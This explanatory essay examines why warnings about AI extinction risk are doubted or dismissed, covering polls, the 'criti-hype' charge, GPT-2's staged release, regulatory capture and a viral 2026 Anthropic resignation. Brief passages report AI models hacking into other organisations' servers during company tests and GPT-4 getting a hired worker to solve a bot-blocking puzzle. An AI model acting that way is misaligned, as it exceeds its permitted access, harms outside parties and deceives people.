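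Fear of seeming alarmist is more plausible among researchers, who have reputations to protect. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists failure to discuss the danger openly among the ways AI could lead to catastrophe. It cites an argument that climate scientists may understate their risk estimates to avoid seeming alarmist, and recommends checking whether AI researchers feel comfortable stating their views. If they don't, the public will hear fewer warnings than researchers privately think are justified.

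### Why enthusiasm is easier to see

Public concern about AI mostly shows up when pollsters ask about it. Enthusiasm is visible without polls, because companies announce how many people use their products, how much money investors have put in and when the next model will arrive.

Usage figures also don't show whether users are concerned about AI. In Quinnipiac University's survey, concern and use were both so common that at least 31 percent of Americans must have been worried about AI and used it for research. A company would count all of them as a sign of its success. Investment figures are even less representative of public opinion, since a few funds can put billions of dollars into a company that most people distrust.

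People who talk about AI for a living are also unusually positive about it. In 2025 Pew published a comparison of 5,410 adults from its random panel with more than 1,000 experts. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) describes the experts as people living in the United States who have published on AI. The table includes figures that Yam discussed and one from Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine.

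| View of AI | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| Positive effect on the economy | 69% | 21% |
| Will make people more productive | 74% | 17% |
| Will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Will harm them personally | 15% | 43% |

The gap doesn't show which group is right. Experts know more about AI, but they also tend to earn their living from it, and people who expected it to do harm may have chosen other work. Part of the gap also comes from indecision. A third of the public weren't sure whether AI would benefit or harm them, and Yam compared them to undecided voters.

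Optimism about the next 20 years doesn't rule out serious fears. In MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 international experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. But they were assessing risks, while Pew's experts were comparing good and bad effects. Most AI researchers also don't share the fear of extinction, according to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which draws on a University College London survey of more than 4,000 of them.

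Someone who works in AI and warns of extinction may therefore be outnumbered at work, even if much of the public would take the warning seriously. They will notice their colleagues' reactions most, and these are a poor guide to public opinion. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Yam for 80,000 Hours, admitted that he and nearly everyone he talks to about AI were "completely out of touch" with how most Americans feel. Among the public, 36 percent thought people were making AI a smaller deal than they should, and only 21 percent thought people were exaggerating it.

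### People who felt ignored

Different people who warn about AI complain about different listeners. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) criticises prominent commentators who dismiss the risk. It argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it, and it calls on national academies and scientific journals to remind everyone of such basic principles. Polls showing that the public is worried don't resolve this complaint, because the commentators may still be ignoring the principle.

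Others blame their own side. *We should have focused on AI risk communication for public*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses regret that people working on AI safety neglected the general public. It also complains that AI companies, which know the most about their models' capabilities and risks, almost always talk more about the capabilities.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the lack of reaction surprises people who work on AI safety because they find it hard to imagine others responding differently than they did. "We were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", they write. This resembles the false consensus effect. Someone who changed careers after reading about extinction may expect anyone who believes the argument to do something comparable. If a neighbour agrees and then changes the subject, they may think the neighbour wasn't listening.

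Researchers who don't fear extinction can feel unheard too. According to the technology newsletter Tech Brew (2025), the team behind the University College London survey complained that the range of views in the field was "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, add that these voices draw attention to extreme threats as well as extreme promises. A researcher who worries about biased software may therefore feel that Geoffrey Hinton's warnings draw attention away from that problem as much as Sam Altman's promises do.

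## Why are warnings about AI taken for marketing, distraction or panic?

Many people who dismiss warnings about AI object mainly to the purpose they think the warnings serve. Some see the warnings as advertising for AI. Others say they distract from harms already happening, spread panic, or help companies and campaigners shape the law in their own favour. Anyone who accepts one of these charges has a reason to disbelieve a warning, however fully the news reports it.

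### Danger as an advertisement

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype". *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) defines it as criticism that depends on and adds to the hype about the technology it criticizes. For example, a campaigner who warns that an app can control voters' minds has accepted the seller's claim that the app works. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast with Vinsel, applies the idea to predictions that AI will fire nuclear weapons or turn everyone into paperclips.

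Criti-hype can also lead to bad law. Companies sell "emotion AI", software that is supposed to read people's feelings, and *To Be, Or Not To Be?* treats it as unable to do what its makers promise. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act focused on mass emotional manipulation, which would be a threat only if the software worked well. Campaigners persuaded lawmakers to focus instead on the harm it actually does. A rule against manipulation alone might have left job applicants unprotected from software that misjudges them.

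Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, are probably the best-known critics who call warnings about AI marketing. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender called doomerism, the belief that AI will probably destroy humanity, "another kind of AI hype". She argued that doomers and promoters both present AI as imminent and inevitable, and differ only over whether it will kill everyone or solve every problem.

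AI companies publish frightening stories about their own products. In one of the best known, GPT-4, an OpenAI model, got a hired worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. OpenAI told the story in GPT-4's system card, a document that describes a model's training, failures and safety problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that the system card left out the testers' prompts and interventions, which made the model look more independent than it was. Companies publish these documents voluntarily, and the article suggests that the companies exaggerate the danger because awed retellings bring them better publicity than they could buy.

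In October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering selling shares to the public, Serazio renewed the charge that warnings about AI are marketing. He argued that companies worth so much need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end history. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails", he wrote. He counted the warnings of Amodei and of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, as part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

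But Serazio also accepts that the risks can be real, so the charge that warnings advertise AI is a weak reason to doubt those risks. If a warning advertises AI whatever the speaker intends, a sincere and accurate warning does so just as effectively as a cynical one, and the advertising effect is not evidence for or against the danger.

Bender leaves out that AI's promoters and the people who warn of extinction disagree about whether anyone can control AI, which matters a good deal to a customer. People who warn of extinction also don't generally treat AI as inevitable. The open letters asked for a pause in 2023 and a ban in 2025, which would be pointless if nobody could stop AI.

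There is also little evidence that fear sells AI. In the American experiment with mock news articles, reading about AI's risks made people more pessimistic about its effects and more favourable to regulation, neither of which an advertiser would want. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) writes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe, and takes this as a sign of how novel the AI companies' approach is. It could equally be a sign that emphasising a product's dangers is a poor way to sell it to the public. Investors may react differently, since they profit from a technology's power and bear only a small part of its risks.

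Another reply is that some people were worried before they had anything to sell. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) defends Elon Musk by noting that he gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before critics first accused him of using the danger to sell things. The donation makes it less likely that he invented his fears for publicity, but it doesn't rule out that they helped his business, and he has since founded an AI company.

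The charge fits people without an AI product much less well. Geoffrey Hinton left Google before he signed the statement on extinction, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sells no AI, although it depends on donors who share its fears. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which one ending is human extinction. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had resigned from OpenAI about a year before publishing it, although Hanna told KQED that he worked there. He had also refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, expecting to lose his shares as a result, but it later let him keep them.

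### The harms already here

Some critics argue that warnings of extinction distract from the harm AI does now. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender name wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and health care. In their view, lawmakers and journalists have limited time, and attention to an imaginary danger leaves less of it for these harms. They complain that AI executives who met President Joe Biden in 2023 made "toothless" voluntary commitments that hinted at apocalyptic threats instead of emphasising real ones. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, made a similar argument that year about money and legislators' attention.

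People who are more hopeful about AI also call the warnings a distraction. According to the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker and her colleagues argued in the Journal of Medical Ethics that predictions of distant disaster distract from AI's benefits as well as its present harms.

Hanna's example of how lawmakers can spend their time on the remote danger is a Senate forum in late 2023, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked participants for their "P(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI brings catastrophe. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk also dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The British government said it was not playing down bias or job losses, and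 that existing international and national processes were better places to deal with them.

Other evidence from 2023 suggests that concern about present harms did not decline. Biden's executive order on AI came five months after the statement on extinction and covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". In August the Ford Foundation gave her organisation $1.33 million over three years, much more than any of its earlier grants to the group. In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found no good evidence that extinction stories make readers less concerned about other harms. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for exposing exaggerated claims about AI, has publicly said he was wrong about distraction. He thinks that campaigners on present harms and campaigners on catastrophe have often helped each other since the executive order, though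 they are generally unwilling to work together.

Nobody can know what the executive order would have contained without the extinction statement, so this evidence can't rule out some loss of attention. The dispute is also partly about how likely the danger is. A person who thinks AI has a one in five chance of killing everyone won't see that as a distraction, while Hanna and Bender, who call it a fantasy, would object to spending even an hour on it. They would have to agree on the likelihood before they could agree on how much attention the danger deserves.

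### Panic and the case of GPT-2

Critics who speak of panic think the fear is out of proportion to the evidence. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* objects that the 2023 letter calling for a pause consisted of rhetorical questions and speculative assumptions, with no evidence that advanced language models posed an unprecedented existential risk. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes about "AI panic", reports in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that a Guardian journalist said the newspaper's article on worst cases for AI had five times as many readers as the one on best cases.

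Serazio describes an alarm over AI that sounds like the autumn of 2026, then reveals that it dates from March 2023. Readers will notice that no catastrophe has happened in the three and a half years since. The March 2023 letter gave no date for one, so its signatories have not been proved wrong, but the missing date also makes them hard to prove wrong at all. That is a fair complaint against any warning without a date.

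The standard example of an AI false alarm came before ChatGPT, in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said that it would not release the trained model because of its "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It released a much smaller version instead, which it called "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It worried that people would use such models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale.

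OpenAI had expressed concern about misuse of GPT-2 and described its caution as an experiment, but reporters made this sound like a firm verdict on the model. A 2019 World Economic Forum article was headlined "Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous to release". Seven years later, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* still presented "too dangerous to release" as OpenAI's own declaration.

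When OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, specialists disagreed about whether it was being responsible or seeking attention. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) discusses the accusation that the company was trying to generate hype. Its author, a former OpenAI intern, had struggled in 2016 to find a single plausible sentence in the output of a similar system, and was shocked by how well GPT-2 wrote a story about English-speaking unicorns. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, made a case for release because few people had yet done so thoughtfully. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* supported the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without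 backing them up, whether or not it was right to withhold the model.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages so that it could study the effects of each version before publishing a larger one. The first had 124 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Larger versions followed over the next six months, up to 774 million parameters, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. In November 2019 the company released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", The Verge reported in *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019).

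To many people this looked like an admission that there had been nothing to fear. But OpenAI had warned of a possible misuse, and nine months without obvious misuse are only weak evidence that the risk wasn't real. The delay may have helped, or GPT-2 may have written too clumsily to be worth misusing. The general concern now looks more reasonable than the episode's reputation suggests. Hanna and Bender, who reject talk of extinction, have a concern close to the one OpenAI had in 2019. They describe machine-written text as an "insidious pollutant" of the information people rely on, and Hanna says that nobody has a reliable way to detect it.

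In 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder, the evidence for doing so was much better than it had been for GPT-2, because the model had found thousands of security flaws in operating systems and browsers. EFF's complaint about GPT-2 would therefore apply much less here. Still, people who remember GPT-2 as a publicity stunt may assume the Mythos announcement was another one and not look at the flaws.

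### Do false alarms reduce trust?

Research on storms suggests that false alarms sometimes lead to deaths. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared American tornadoes in areas where different shares of tornado warnings had been false alarms. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed between 12 and 29 percent more people than otherwise expected, perhaps because people there had learned to ignore the warnings.

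In 1996, officials told people on the South Carolina coast to leave before two hurricanes, both of which came ashore in North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, found that most residents did not regard the unnecessary evacuations as a reason to stay at home next time. When a hurricane misses, people can still see it on the weather map and understand why forecasters were worried. They may have no such evidence after a tornado warning that comes to nothing.

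GPT-2 is more like the tornado warning in this respect, since few members of the public could see what might have gone wrong. The comparison is loose, though, because forecasters issue many warnings of the same kind, and residents learn within hours or days whether each was right. People who warn of extinction can't build such a record, because nobody would survive an extinction to confirm that the warning was right. The public can judge them only on smaller predictions, such as what the next models will be able to do. People may also blame the whole field for one company's mistake, which would be unfair to researchers who never thought GPT-2 dangerous. No comparable study seems to have followed people's trust in AI warnings over time.

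### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers the rules meant to restrain it towards its own interests. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists several ways talk of existential risk could help AI companies do this. Such talk gives executives a leading part in debates about regulation, as the experts on the danger, and lets them call for rules about future systems while avoiding rules for the products they already sell. It also takes attention away from legal problems such as copyright. The paper caricatures their message to regulators as "you should be scared out of your mind, and only we can help you". A large company might also welcome expensive safety requirements if smaller rivals couldn't afford to meet them.

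Kayser-Bril, who works for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making, compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. In 1953 American cigarette executives facing evidence of harm decided to ask for more research, and other industries later copied them. He argues that AI companies found a better method, which was to talk about a future catastrophe while politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. He notes that European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement, and seconds later praised the companies' voluntary rules in the United States. According to Kayser-Bril, she pushed a few months later to weaken much of the AI Act.

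The order of events is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the warning caused the retreat. Companies and governments had many other reasons to want a weaker law, including fear of falling behind the United States. The AI Act passed in 2024 covers software used in hiring and policing as well as the most powerful models, so concern about catastrophe did not replace the older worries. Kayser-Bril observes that none of the executives who signed the March 2023 letter asking for a pause then paused. That is a good reason to doubt Musk, who started a competing AI company that year, but it isn't evidence about the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who hadn't signed.

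A better test is how the companies respond when a strict law is proposed. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, while campaigners who warn of extinction supported it. If the warnings were meant to bring about such laws, OpenAI should have supported the bill too. The case is still consistent with a weaker charge, that companies talk about catastrophe because it postpones regulation altogether.

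### An organised movement

Weiss-Blatt is more interested in who pays the campaigners. She traces much of the alarm to two overlapping movements, rationalism and effective altruism. Rationalism grew up around websites such as LessWrong and aims to improve people's reasoning, while effective altruists try to work out how donors can do the most good. She says that three very rich men, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, are responsible for the spread of hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk from AI. The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter asking for a pause, received a cryptocurrency donation worth over half a billion dollars in 2021. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, also boasted in 2024 that its ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI developers.

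Weiss-Blatt asks reporters to tell readers who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds the work. That seems reasonable, and readers should get the same information about people who promise that AI will cure diseases. But while funding explains how a belief spread, it doesn't show that the belief is false. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener worried about controlling machines decades before effective altruism existed, and Hinton became alarmed without a grant from the movement.

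Her account also fits badly with the theory that warnings serve the industry. She complains that the movement wants to make developers legally liable, give governments exclusive control of laboratories and ban private commercial AI, all of which would be bad for OpenAI's shareholders. But another of its proposals, restricting models that anyone can download, could help established companies by removing free competitors. Critics would have a stronger case if they said which proposal helped which company.

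### Whom audiences believe

Accusations about motive work because people judge a message partly by its source. The classic demonstration is Hovland and Weiss's *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), which gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. One article, on whether atomic submarines were practical, was attributed either to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The net share of students who moved towards an article's position was 23 percent when the source seemed trustworthy and about 7 percent when it didn't. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the argument without connecting it to the source. A warning that people dismiss as advertising might therefore have more effect a month later.

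Listeners give more weight to a statement that goes against the speaker's interests. *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, 1966) found that a convicted criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but was persuasive when he argued for stronger ones.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this is sensible. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an AI executive privately believes AI could cause a catastrophe. An executive who believes it would say so in public 90 percent of the time. One who doesn't would still say so 60 percent of the time, because it makes the product sound powerful. After hearing the warning, the listener should put the chance that the executive is sincere at

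(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.27.

Now suppose the speaker is an employee who must give up a valuable job to give the warning, and that 10 percent of employees who believed it would do so, compared with 1 percent of those who didn't. The same formula gives a probability of sincerity of 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.008), or 71 percent. The executive's warning is weaker evidence of sincerity, but the listener would still be wrong to treat it as evidence of a lie. Even the employee's sacrifice is evidence only of sincerity, and sincere people can be mistaken about AI.

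In a 2024 essay quoted by Barkett, Amodei explained that he had avoided talking about AI's benefits partly because companies that do so "can come off like propagandists". He evidently expected people to find warnings more credible than promises. But once audiences know an executive has reasoned this way, the warnings can look like a tactic too.

Young Americans don't seem to trust Amodei much more than his competitors. In August 2026 CNBC and Generation Lab asked over 1,000 adults aged 18 to 34 which of nine technology executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, with 35 percent, and that 69 percent did not trust Altman. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) put trust in Amodei at 24 percent and in Sundar Pichai of Google at 26 percent.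 Some respondents may simply not have known who Amodei was. Distrust of the industry is not confined to America. Most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, although they dislike tobacco and gambling firms far more, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*

On 13 November 2026, YouGov asked Americans how trustworthy they consider the leaders of major AI companies as a group (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders*, 2026). General trust is a poor guide to how people receive a warning, because someone who thinks car makers are dishonest will still believe one that recalls a model for faulty brakes. To measure how the source of a warning affects the way people receive it, a pollster could show everyone the same sentence about losing control of AI and attribute it at random to a chief executive, a former employee or a university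 researcher.

When experts disagree, their motives matter more to the public, because most people can't judge the technical argument for themselves. *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that in experiments, giving a range or a probability usually did no harm to an audience's trust or belief, while reporting that experts disagreed tended to reduce them. A researcher who says there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe may therefore lose little trust by admitting the uncertainty, but could lose a great deal when another professor calls the idea science fiction.

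### Sceptics against alarmists

That other professor is often a capability sceptic. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the existential threat of AI, with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute among the speakers. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) presented the panel as the latest stage of Sanders's "descent into doomerism". Sanders has long criticised large corporations, so Bender and Hanna were mocking a politician who might have supported them on wages and surveillance.

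Sceptics of AI are attacked too. The technology journalist Casey Newton wrote an article called "The phony comforts of AI skepticism", and Stiefel's *Weighing in on AI Hype and Risk* recounts the quarrel it set off. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known sceptics, complained that Newton had misrepresented him. Marcus doubts that language models are reliable, and he has also called for regulation of AI and signed the letter asking for a pause. His position is consistent, because an unreliable system can do a lot of damage when people put it in charge of something important, but it is hard to fit into an argument between people who think AI is useless and people who think it will take over.

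Companies can use each group of critics to answer the other. An executive facing demands for a halt can quote sceptics who call extinction a fantasy. When a sceptic says the product doesn't work, the same executive can point to eminent scientists who fear its power. A member of the public who hears both criticisms may conclude that the critics don't know what they are talking about. Nobody seems to have tested how often this happens. An experiment could show people a risk warning, a sceptical article or both, then measure how worried they are and whether they want regulation.

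Some of the two camps' claims conflict, so they can't simply agree to respect each other's views. In Scientific American, Hanna and Bender compared chatbots to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toys that give random answers to questions. That comparison is very hard to reconcile with a model that finds thousands of security flaws, and a reader who still believed it would have little reason to take Anthropic's caution about Mythos seriously. But people worried about catastrophe could share Hanna and Bender's complaint that outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's claims about GPT-4. If independent researchers could examine the models, a company would find it harder to exaggerate what its product can do or how dangerous it is.

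## Why did a resignation in September 2026 reach the public, and what followed?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years on pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

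Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that the researcher said OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they expected any rival to be less careful. He urged other researchers to consider demanding different conditions instead of keeping their heads down.

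### Five days in September

Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with *The Wall Street Journal* before he posted, according to *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026). He gave more interviews the same day. The country singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take him seriously.

Senior colleagues soon agreed with Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He wrote that staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Another Anthropic team leader, posting in a personal capacity, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at the company, called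 Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Coxon also gave up money by leaving. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. That makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which would rise if frightening talk made AI companies look more valuable, but could lose much of their value if a government took his warning seriously.

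In the same interview, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people at the company justify pressing ahead.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on 12 September with a long essay calling on the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing AI development. ABC News reported his warning that a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the essay, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026).

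It is easy to endorse a slowdown before anyone slows down. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training while they investigated security incidents. But on the day Coxon posted, OpenAI told reporters that it had started training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

### How many people saw it?

Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn’t?* that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023.

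| Warning | Date | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google and speaks to *The New York Times* | May 2023 | No comparable count |
| Jan Leike resigns from OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million views |
| Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
| Employees of AI companies sign an open letter | July 2026 | About 1,400 signatures by September |
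| Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 150 million views in about two days |

The March 2023 letter calling for a pause also has no comparable count. Leike had led safety research at OpenAI, and wrote that its safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sharma worked on Anthropic's safeguards and wrote that "the world is in peril". The July letter asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, and its signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist.

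Reports of the size of Coxon's audience differ partly because it was growing quickly. Axios reported 115 million views in its article about his interview on Wednesday, the day after he posted. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, reported over 150 million on Thursday afternoon. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* attributes that figure to Bloomberg and cites Wired's report that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people.

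One of those figures is for a single post and the other is for several. X also counts a view each time it shows a post on a screen, including when someone scrolls past it or sees it again. If the average account saw the post three times, 150 million views would mean 50 million accounts, many of them outside the United States. Lichtenberg makes a similar mistake when he treats more than 100 million views as more than 100 million accounts.

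Repeat views inflate every count, so the comparison with earlier resignations is more reliable than the totals. Coxon's post got about 25 times as many views as Leike's, and about 150 times as many as Sharma's in a similar period. X may have changed how it promotes posts between 2024 and 2026, which would affect the comparison with Leike, but that is unlikely to explain most of a gap this large.

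### Hacking incidents and data centres

During the summer, AI companies had disclosed a series of break-ins by their own models. In July OpenAI revealed that models it was testing had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Days later Anthropic said three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests, and Meta reported a similar case in early August. ABC News notes that people had disabled some guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Even so, the disclosures gave readers real examples of AI systems doing things nobody had asked them to do.

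Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He thinks the Hugging Face incident and a run of AI breakthroughs in mathematics then made people outside the industry start to think they should pay attention.

Opposition to data centres gave the public another reason to distrust AI companies. In early 2026, surveys by several organisations found that opinion had moved from a roughly even three-way split to majority opposition. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. By September, 77 percent of Reuters/Ipsos respondents were worried about higher electricity prices. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reports that only 4 percent strongly supported new data centres in their communities.

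Data centres turned AI into a local political issue for many people who had no other objection to it. People could worry about their electricity bills without believing that AI might cause human extinction. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, how much people used AI did not predict whether they later opposed data centres. Politicians facing angry voters also had a reason to respond to Coxon that they wouldn't have had in 2023.

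Neither explanation is enough alone. Sharma resigned in the month when opinion on data centres was turning, and his post got about a million views. More than a thousand employees signed the July letter, which came after the Hugging Face incident and at a time when most people already opposed local data centres. If those conditions had been sufficient, the letter should have caused much the same reaction as Coxon's post.

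### Support from insiders, and publicity

Coxon's phrase "kill us all" was much blunter and easier to understand than the letter's policy language about "deliberately pacing" development. Hubinger then confirmed the warning in equally plain words. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* argues that his confirmation made the warning "vastly more explosive", and compares it to the head of safety at Boeing telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

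Hubinger's support probably helped, since a company can dismiss one unhappy former employee more easily than the person in charge of the problem. Researchers would need hourly view counts for both posts to measure how much it helped. If Coxon's post was already spreading at full speed before Hubinger wrote his, Hubinger's support may not have caused its success.

Publicity also helped the post spread early on. *The Wall Street Journal* ran an exclusive, and Joe Rogan's very popular podcast released an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, the same day. Lambert suspects that Coxon told AI safety groups about his plans that morning and asked them to share the post. Lambert offers no direct evidence, but says such requests are normal practice. He calls the result "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign, because nobody involved expected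 the post to spread so far.

Planning can't have been the main difference from earlier warnings, because Hinton, who was far better known, also announced his departure through a major newspaper. Coxon wasn't the first to risk money either, since Kokotajlo had done so when he left OpenAI.

### Availability cascades

Part of the explanation may be a general process, unrelated to Coxon or AI, that the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade". People who keep hearing a claim find it easier to believe, so they repeat it too. Lichtenberg applies the idea to Coxon's post and stresses that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

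In a related process, called an information cascade, people reasonably copy those who spoke before them. Suppose each person gets a private hint about whether an alarm is justified, and each hint is right two times in three. The first two people say what their own hints suggest. If both call the alarm justified, a third person whose hint suggests otherwise has two hints against one and should agree with them. Everyone after that is in the same position, so a thousand people may end up agreeing based on only two hints. If the alarm is false, the first two hints will both be wrong one time in nine (1/3 × 1/3).

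Real people don't take turns so neatly, and many repeated Coxon's words to mock him. Still, the example shows why 150 million views add nothing to the evidence for his claim. Hubinger's post did add some evidence, because he knew what Anthropic's alignment researchers had achieved, whereas a celebrity who told her followers to listen was passing on somebody else's judgement.

Small chance events early on can also determine which post spreads widely. X's software may have shown Coxon's post to a few widely followed accounts in its first hour and never done the same for Sharma's. If so, part of the difference between one million views and 150 million was luck, which comparing the two texts would not reveal.

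### Why one case can't separate the explanations

By September 2026 the hacking incidents, the anger about data centres, the support from insiders and the publicity had come together, and one post then reached the public. We can't test what would have happened without Hubinger's reply, or if the same resignation had been published before the Hugging Face incident. The causes may also have depended on one another. A cascade starts more easily among people who are already worried, and insiders may have spoken more freely because the post was getting attention.

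The earlier warnings help only a little in explaining why Coxon's resignation reached the public. Sharma and the July signatories lacked some of his advantages, but they also differed from him in wording, format and timing, so there are far more possible causes than cases to test them against. Later resignations would be more useful evidence. If several equally blunt ones attracted little notice while the public was still worried about AI, that would suggest luck or novelty played a large part in September.

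### What critics said about the post

The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". She wanted evidence of specific negligence that somebody could correct, and expected general alarm to produce "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said that Coxon was not a whistleblower, because he had revealed nothing secret about either company. Forlini, who quotes them both, agreed that Coxon had named no project to shut down, no manager to replace and no law to pass. A friend who reports on the arts had asked Forlini what to do about the coming apocalypse, and Coxon's post did not answer that question.

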